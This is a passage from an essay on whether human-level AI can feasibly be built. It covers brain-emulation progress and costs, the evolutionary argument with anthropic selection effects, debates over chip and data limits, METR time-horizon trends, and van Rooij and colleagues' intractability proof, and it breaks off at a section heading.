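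Deutsch's argument shows that human-level AI is possible in principle, but not that it is feasible. A program that needed more memory than all the matter in the galaxy could hold would satisfy the principle but be useless. The argument also provides no method for finding the program, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reply that nobody could ever write a mathematical model of a system as complex as the brain. Deutsch himself was very confident in the long-run claim but had a low opinion of the methods then in use. He thought the field had made almost no progress towards general intelligence and lacked a basic philosophical insight into how people create new explanations.

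### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a plan to record the activity of a living brain, map the structure of a dead one, and use both to build a computer model that behaves like the original. This is more modest than simulating a brain atom by atom, which nobody would do in practice.

They call the result an emulation only if it behaves that way for the same underlying reasons, whereas a simulation need only produce the same outputs. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the memory, or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the project, said in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human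 brain simulation* that language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture.

Mapping has advanced furthest. In 1986 researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that this map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, which makes it the largest brain map so far. They add that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

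| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, several times | about half |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, with checking still under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of cortex | about a million |
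| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | very small local samples |

The neuron counts in the table come from *Research Report* (2025), and most of the rest comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) divides the distance from worm to human into three jumps: roughly 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold from fly to mouse and 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Researchers have completed the first jump.

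The largest map has grown about 550-fold in forty years. A human brain has over half a million times as many neurons as the mapped fly, so the same average rate of growth would produce a human map around 2110. That date is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes that the rate of progress from worms to flies will continue through mice and people. But the calculation does suggest that Chalmers's "within centuries" is plausible.

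Cost is a large part of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping each neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the money pays people to correct the computer's tracing of each cell. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing another $7–21 billion. Better AI tracing has since made checking cost about as much as imaging, at least for pieces of a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Storage would still be a problem for a human brain, whose images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion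 terabytes.

Recording a living brain may be harder than mapping a dead one. Researchers can take years to slice and photograph preserved tissue, but they have to capture a living brain's activity as it happens, without killing the animal. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to pick out each cell's individual signals. In mice, the most anyone has recorded is about 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make full recordings of mammal brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then inferring the behaviour of human neurons from a brain map. Nobody yet knows whether that inference can work, and the feasibility of human emulation may depend on it.

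A map of the brain's connections alone doesn't specify a working brain. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong the connections are or how chemicals in the surrounding fluid alter them. Researchers also disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Some think neurons and their connections will be enough, while others would include supporting cells, hormones or individual molecules. The body may matter too. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map in which many local circuits throughout the fly's nervous system coordinate its behaviour, which challenges the idea that control is centralised.

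In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but its model showed the gap between a map and an emulation. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" for the model, which controlled a simulated body. It combined the graph of connections, their strengths as estimated by counting synapses, a record of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple model of a neuron. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". A model with only those ingredients can't learn and has no hormones, so it falls well short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation. It is still remarkable that such a simple model produced recognisable behaviour. If coarse models do well, emulation may need much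 less biological detail than pessimists fear.

Larger simulations exist, but they are based on less detailed data. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex at rest, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Other groups have run networks close to the size of a human brain, with much simpler neurons. These tests show that computers can run a network that large, but not that it is wired like a human brain, because nobody has a full map of a human brain's wiring. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, though it was still unclear whether the plan was feasible or useful.

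Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to working directly on brain emulation. Slow progress by a field that small is weak evidence that the task is impossible. Chalmers offers "seat-of-the-pants" estimates of how long it might take. He expects people to simulate single cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, then allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and a third for the body and its surroundings. The second premise looks likely on that timescale, but much less likely by 2050.

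### Whether an emulation would be AI

The third premise is the easiest to defend if intelligence is defined by behaviour. An emulation of a competent accountant would answer tax questions as the accountant would. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence, for this argument, means behaviour and dispositions to behave, which sets aside John Searle's objection that a program could behave like a person and still understand nothing.

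Several critics objected that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replies that people could include these things too. They could put the emulated brain in a robot, or simulate a body and a society around it. This would take more computing power than emulating a brain alone, but it raises no new difficulty in principle.

A brain emulation would also match human abilities more evenly than other kinds of AI. Computers already far surpass humans in many fields, so an AI system designed from scratch would probably be far above the human level at some tasks before it reached that level at others. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) suggest in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that uniformly human-level performance is unlikely, except perhaps through close emulation.

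### The argument from evolution

Chalmers has a second argument, which doesn't depend on copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding. People have both, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the situation to the history of flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly. Aeroplanes later did so without flapping their wings.

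Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. They estimate that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, assume each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and round the total up to 10^25 neurons to include other animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10^16. Computers had recently been getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply their power by about 10^15, which is only just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

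Engineers wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. They could run the computer on electricity instead of evolving a way for cells to get energy, and they could select for intelligence alone, while natural selection also favored surviving parasites and harsh winters. Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

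The second version is more general. If evolution, a blind search, found human intelligence without extraordinary luck, then workable designs can't be very rare, and clever engineers will probably find one by some route. This optimism about engineers needs separate support. Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, which is surprisingly hard to establish.

### Why human existence doesn't reveal the odds

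Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on one in ten planets that have life, or on only one in 10^1000, which would leave no realistic hope of finding another case in the observable universe. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so they would find intelligent ancestors in their past whatever the odds were.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence is available only to those in a position to observe it. It undermines the step from "evolution produced human intelligence" to "producing human intelligence isn't very hard". How much it undermines that step depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the question with a story about a coin.

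If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. What should she think about the coin?

According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from the people who actually exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she knows her room number. When she learns the number, the two effects cancel out and the odds are even.

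The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Far more people in humanity's position would exist if it did, so on this assumption someone who started out undecided should consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, easy evolution would still be far more likely. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that many will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The assumption also has the strange implication that anyone who gives the slightest chance to there being infinitely many people like them must become certain of it.

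Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved does not distinguish the two cases, because in both, all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. The evidence has to come from facts that observers would not necessarily find.

### Crows, octopuses and locks

Some of that evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The selection effect guarantees that humans will find every necessary step towards intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find the same steps among the ancestors of an octopus.

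The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Elephants evolved similar abilities, as did crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving this kind of cleverness from a simple nervous system had required an extremely unlikely event, it would be very odd for several animals to have done it separately.

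These animals are limited evidence. They all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once, so that step could have been extremely improbable. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many different lines of animals but always use proteins that a common ancestor already had. And a crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation.

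The other evidence, noticed by the physicist Brandon Carter, is that intelligence took most of the available time to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the expanding Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. There is no obvious reason why the time evolution typically needs should be close to the lifetime of a star, rather than much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared early. So Carter inferred that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth run out of time before intelligence evolves. This counts against the evolutionary argument.

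Hanson uses an analogy with locks to show what else can be inferred from the timing. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the hardest three would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. In the rare successful attempts, each of the three hard locks takes about a quarter of an hour, because an attempt in which any of them took much longer would have failed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in a successful attempt. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took.

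A hard step in evolution is one that would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. If Earth would have stayed habitable for 5.6 billion years, then among planets that complete all the steps, the share that finish at least as early as Earth is about (4.5/5.6)^n. This is a little over 20 per cent for seven hard steps, about 1 per cent for twenty, and about three in ten billion for a hundred. Evolution on Earth therefore probably went through only a handful of hard steps. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) favours five if Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with the evolution of humans as the last.

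This rules out a world in which intelligence needed hundreds of separate improbable steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. But the method doesn't show how improbable each step was, and a single step could account for all of the 1 in 10^1000. Evidence from other animals can't exclude such a step either, because none of them reached the human level. Both kinds of evidence are therefore compatible with one extremely lucky step between clever animals and humans, and this possibility would worry an AI researcher most.

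Some scientists doubt that there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that humans arrived late because Earth's surface had only recently become suitable for them, or for some of the steps leading to them. On this view, intelligence may be a probable result once a planet has the right conditions. That would strengthen the evolutionary argument considerably, though it would also remove the basis for estimating the number of hard steps from the leftover time.

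Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't refute it. The self-indication assumption very strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, while the self-sampling assumption gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support. The data are still consistent with the evolution of intelligence being extremely hard, but they rule out many of the ways it could have been hard, so people should be somewhat more confident in human-level AI than they would be otherwise.

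In his reply, Chalmers accepts that doubts about complexity and selection effects make the evolutionary argument secondary to the emulation argument. The emulation argument has a clear advantage here because brains already exist. Somebody who copies one doesn't have to find the design again, however lucky evolution had to be to produce it.

### From one brain to every job

AI Impacts gives two reasons for caution about treating the brain as proof. The first is that its definition of human-level AI covers virtually every task, which is more than any single brain can do. A brain might have room for the knowledge of only one career. If so, a machine that could do any job would need to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more.

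AI Impacts argues that taking the whole population of brains as the standard removes this worry about cost, because each extra task costs only the labour of the person who does it. The same would apply to emulations, because a company that had emulated a thousand specialists could store them all and run only the one it needed. Emulating one average brain would be enough to meet Chalmers's definition. Meeting the stricter definition would require emulating many different brains, but after the first success the rest should be much easier.

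The second caution is that something can exist and still be impractical to make on purpose, as with the exact state of Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. People make new human brains by having children, but they don't need to know how a brain works or specify its structure to do so. AI Impacts points out that making brains this way doesn't straightforwardly show that people can make any other kind of intelligent system.

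Emulation comes closer to the Niagara problem than other routes do, because it needs a usable description of a particular object. At present, producing that description would take trillions of dollars and zettabytes of images. A brain is a better prospect than the waterfall because it tolerates more error. Human brains differ in their wiring, and each one changes from day to day and loses cells with age, yet nearly everyone can hold a conversation. An emulation that was wrong in many details might still be as intelligent as the person it came from, even if it was no longer quite the same person.

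## Whether continued improvement reaches human level or stops short

Most AI researchers are improving machines that aren't meant to copy a brain. A popular argument concludes that these machines must also reach human level, as long as people keep improving them. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gave a well-known version in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He makes three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. He adds that the speed of improvement doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

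Harris needs the third assumption because his main subject is machines far more intelligent than people. The first two are meant to show that AI will reach human level, but they leave open whether continued improvement would get that far.

Suppose human ability is 1 and AI ability after t years is 0.9 − 0.5e^(−0.2t). AI then starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.72 after five years, 0.83 after ten and 0.89 after twenty. It improves every year but never reaches 0.9, because each year's gain is about 82 per cent of the previous one.

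Harris presents his audience with two possibilities. Either progress in AI stops, which he thinks would take something like a nuclear war, or machines improve year after year until they are smarter than people. He doesn't consider the possibility that machines improve every year and still fall short of human level.

A few years of good progress wouldn't show which kind of curve AI is on. If its ability followed 1.1 − 0.7e^(−0.14t) instead, it would also start at 0.4 and would reach 0.64 after three years, compared with 0.63 on the first curve. But it would pass human level in the fourteenth year.

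Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made a similar objection to Chalmers's argument that AI would go from human level to far beyond it. He pointed out that a series of increases approaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had defined every step in his series as at least some fixed amount. This answers the mathematical point but doesn't show that steps of that size will continue. A minimum gain of 0.01 a year would take AI from 0.4 to 1 within sixty years, but Harris sets no minimum, so his argument needs a separate reason to think that no ceiling lies below human level.

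The brain is part of that reason, since it shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts. AI Impacts adds that brains evolved under limits on energy and head size that machines don't share, and that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip can run two billion cycles in that time. It knows of no reason to think that brains are near the limits of intelligence in general, although people have reached the limit on a few tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which they can play perfectly. So the laws of physics seem unlikely to stop machines at, say, nine tenths of human ability. Limits on money, data or ideas could still stop progress short of human level.

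### Chips, energy and cost

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods that let large models run in less memory, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that digital computing is close to its physical limits. A chip has to do arithmetic and also move the numbers to where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic very efficient, but they help much less with moving data, because the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle, waiting for data.

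Dettmers argues that the performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While chips were improving exponentially, AI companies could make steady gains with roughly steady spending. Now their spending has to grow exponentially, and he thought this left one or two more years of scaling, meaning progress from bigger models and more computing power.

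Dan Fu, who works on AI software efficiency at Together AI, answered within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and systems that answer users often use less than 10 per cent. The models of late 2025 had also been trained on older hardware, before companies began using clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

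Using every chip perfectly would make training five times as productive, but nobody achieves that. Fu's first point is another one-time gain, which raises the limit on progress but doesn't remove it. Dettmers could add that low utilisation is to be expected if chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The two men debated these points in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* A few more doublings may still be enough if human level is close, but neither side's figures about chips show how far away it is.

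The rule that steady progress takes exponential resources doesn't by itself imply a ceiling, either. If each equal step in ability costs ten times as much as the one before, ability rises with the logarithm of spending, and a logarithm has no upper limit. But budgets are limited, and if the first step cost $1 billion, the fifth step after it would cost $100 trillion, nearly as much as the whole world produces in a year. This assumes that methods stay the same. If better methods cut the cost of any given result by two thirds every year, a step that needs ten times the resources would fit within the old budget after about two years.

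Dettmers himself gives some evidence that better methods can make up for a shortage of resources. He writes that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have caught up with the leading models without many resources, and that they might build the best model if they find ideas that don't depend on scale. But catching up usually takes fewer resources than going first, so their success doesn't show that better methods alone would keep improving the best models.

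Energy seems to limit present machines more than AI in general. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has itself reached an energy limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply two larger brains. Data centres don't have that limit, and one that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains. If that isn't enough for human-level AI, the machines must be very inefficient compared with a brain, which leaves a lot of room to improve them.

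### Data and ideas

Language models learn from text, and the supply of text is limited. In *Will scaling work?*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic calculates that reaching AGI by making models bigger would take about 100,000 times more data than exists. More efficient algorithms, training on images and video, and reusing the same text would all help, but the sceptic sees these as one-off improvements that can't keep up with exponentially growing demand. The believer replies that anyone whose main objection is a shortage of data has made a major concession, that the method might have worked with more data.

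Models now seem able to produce useful training data for themselves in mathematics and programming, contrary to another of the sceptic's doubts. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, a computer can check each attempt, and the model can learn from the ones that succeed. This form of reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in both fields. It works far less well where nobody can check an answer quickly.

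The shortage is worse for robots. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, and he expects robots to have little impact because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. His example is stitching the sleeves onto a T-shirt, which no robot can do reliably. But he adds that solving this wouldn't be worth much money. People might not bother for that reason, but that isn't a limit on what machines can do.

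People are again a counterexample to any general limit, since they learn from much less data than large language models do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens, while the models train on trillions, and most teenagers can learn to sew on a sleeve in an afternoon. Whether researchers will develop a way for AI to learn from so little data depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

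Dettmers is also pessimistic about new ideas. He argues that two unrelated ideas can multiply each other's effect, but that most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and so add little. He cites a theoretical physicist who told him that all theoretical work in that field is now either incremental refinement or made-up problems. He considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, close to physically optimal.

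One weakness of the comparison with physics is that physicists looking for a deeper theory have no working example to study, whereas AI researchers have a working example of human-level intelligence in the human brain. Even if the transformer is nearly the best design for what it does, brains show that a very different design can learn from less data and run on less power.

AI systems may also make ideas easier to find. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied this from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR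 found most informative. If ideas keep getting harder to find, doubling the speed of research once would only postpone the slowdown, and AI's help would have to keep improving to prevent it.

Many people in the field rely on their record of past discoveries. The investor Paul Graham remarked that AI insiders believe they need several new discoveries to reach AGI, and expect these to arrive because discoveries have come at a good rate so far. Zvi (2025) quotes him in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* and agrees that any sensible projection has to include new methods. Projecting from past discoveries is reasonable over a few years, but over centuries it is the same kind of extrapolation as Harris's and needs the same support.

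### When one method runs out

Many AI experts, like LeCun and Marcus, expect language models to stop short of human level. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, reports that about three quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up these models will lead to AGI.

One of the better arguments for this view concerns learning on the job. AI companies pay for custom environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that people don't have to practice with every piece of software they might need. If models will soon learn for themselves as they work, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent.

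Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Zvi's post, compares language models to an infinite flowchart that gives the right action for every possible sequence of observations. The flowchart would behave exactly like a general intelligence, but no real computer could hold it, and versions small enough to build would be poor imitations. He thinks language models could also match a general intelligence's behaviour perfectly with unlimited computing power, but he expects the computing power to run out well before they get close. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that the models mainly lack the ability to keep learning after training, and that adding it might not require more scale.

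Suppose Ruthenis is right. An idea from Chalmers helps show what would follow for AI in general. He calls a method of building AI *extendible* if people can readily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, since parents can't refine the process to get cleverer and cleverer babies. Training neural networks has been very extendible so far. Chalmers applied the idea to a later step, from human-level AI to something a little better, but it is just as useful below human level.

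McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers could agree, because his step required only a small extension. Someone who holds that AI will eventually reach human level can also agree, because different methods may have different ceilings, and only one method needs a ceiling at or above human level. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Zvi also quotes, notes that chip density grew exponentially for sixty years through a series of technologies, with engineers exploring new approaches as the old ones hit their limits.

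New methods don't guarantee success, however. If human level is 1 and successive methods stop at 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, each improves on the last but none reaches human level. To rule this out, a supporter needs a method that is known to be able to reach it. Brain emulation is the best candidate, because an accurate copy of a human brain would have human ability by construction. The argument from the brain therefore supplies what Harris's argument lacks, but only if people can carry out an emulation or find another method that does as well.

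### What the measurements of 2026 cover

The best-known measurements show AI progress speeding up. If current methods had a ceiling well below human level, progress should by now be slowing as it approached that ceiling.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days (six and a half months) for the record as a whole. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

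The measured lengths are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about twelve hours, and by March she thought her guess was much too low. But the margin of error on that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. METR's later figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't really settle how good her January guess was.

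The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anywhere from about 12 to 62. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could change the doubling time too.

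The change has been more dramatic in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of Claude models. A few years earlier, people mocked such models because they couldn't reliably multiply.

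The results also do not depend on skill at finding odd counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21 per cent of the 372 results OpenAI released in October were counterexamples. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the model made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten. This hardly counts as a failure to reach human level, since no person had solved those problems either.

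Language models have reached research mathematics, so a prediction in 2023 that they would stop short of it would have been wrong. But mathematics and programming are unusual because computers can check the answers, and AI companies have focused their training on both. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in these two fields, and warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up similarly. A fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to be conclusive.

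METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results weaken the hope that AI will keep research going as ideas get harder to find, since deciding what is worth testing is a large part of having a good idea. They don't show a ceiling, because METR did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

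### How much the trends add

Harris was right that progress is evidence, although it is weaker evidence than he supposed. If human level is 1 on some scale, someone might give a 50 per cent chance to there being no ceiling below it and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over possible ceilings between 0.4 and 1. When AI climbs from 0.4 to 0.8, it rules out two thirds of those ceilings, and the person's confidence that there is no ceiling should rise from 50 per cent to 75. At 0.95 it should be about 92 per cent. Some doubt remains until AI reaches human level.

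AI systems have uneven abilities, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so they don't fit the single scale that this argument assumes. Going from 0.4 to well past 1 in mathematics rules out any ceiling below human level there, but judgement or handling cloth could still have a ceiling of 0.5. METR's time horizon could keep doubling for ever while the share of all human tasks that AI can do levels off at 90 per cent, because METR measures it only on the tasks in its collection. Nobody has comparable measurements over time for running a school or calming a frightened patient.

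The main evidence that machines can match people at abilities like these is still the brain, which performs all of them with the same kind of cells. The trends add evidence that existing methods, at prices people already pay, can produce large gains without levelling off. That makes it more likely that human-level AI is feasible as well as physically possible. Several years of steady gains on METR's judgement tasks would therefore now be better evidence for eventual human-level AI than another few doublings in software.

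## Claimed proofs that it cannot be built

Some people accept that the brain is a physical system and that human-level AI is physically possible, but deny that anyone could feasibly build it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that training a machine to behave like a person would take impossibly long. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that nobody could ever obtain a good enough mathematical model of a mind.

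### Problems that take too long

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, so some program would behave as people do. But they object that the field of AI has taken this theoretical possibility to imply "the practical feasibility of realising human(-like or -level) cognition", and that it presents the result as "a short-term inevitability". They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

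The proof is about intractability. A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so fast with the size of the input that no realistic computer could handle anything but small cases. Suppose one method takes n² steps for an input of length n and another takes 2ⁿ. With an input of length 10, they take 100 and 1,024 steps. With an input of length 100, the n² method takes 10,000 steps and the 2ⁿ method takes about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

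Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Most believe that no such method exists for the large family of problems called NP-hard. The proof depends on a belief of this kind, which is widespread but unproven.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation, encoded as a string of up to n bits (0s and 1s), with something a person did in it, encoded as another string. In any situation, some behaviours are human-like and the rest aren't. Dr Ingenia can keep collecting records, and the problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that picks human-like behaviours and fits in a memory of size K.

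The terms are generous. The records contain no errors or bias, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Dr Ingenia may use any method of learning, including ones not yet invented. The program only has to pick human-like behaviours slightly more often than random guessing would, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time. The margin over guessing may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The group argue that if the task is intractable even on these terms, real engineers face a harder one, because their data is messy and they want much better results.

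### How the proof works

The group argue by contradiction. They show that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable.

The task in Perfect-vs-Chance is to tell which of two cases holds for a set of examples, each a string of n bits with a label, 0 or 1. One of the two is guaranteed to hold. In the first, some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly. In the second, no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. This margin is negligible. For example, it is 1/2^100 if n is 10,000 and δ is a half.

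Perfection can be hard to tell from chance, because labels that look random may come from a short rule that scrambles the input thoroughly. Failing to find the rule doesn't show that there isn't one.

Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a tractable method. Anyone with a case of Perfect-vs-Chance could then use it as follows:

1. Give the method the examples, with the strings as "situations", the labels as "behaviours" and K equal to k.
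2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps several times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

The method will eventually find a program that beats a coin toss by a noticeable margin if a perfect program exists, but it can't if no program beats a coin toss. Testing a program takes little computation. Over 40,000 new examples, a program that is right 51 per cent of the time gets about 20,400 right, and coin tosses would do that well only about once in 30,000 attempts. If the method were tractable, this whole procedure for telling the two cases apart would be too. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr Ingenia can't have a tractable method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

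"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and it calls existing systems "decoys". It also argues that building the mind one ability at a time wouldn't help. If engineers could tractably build all the parts and join them together, they would have a tractable method for building the whole, which the paper claims to have proved impossible.

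### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

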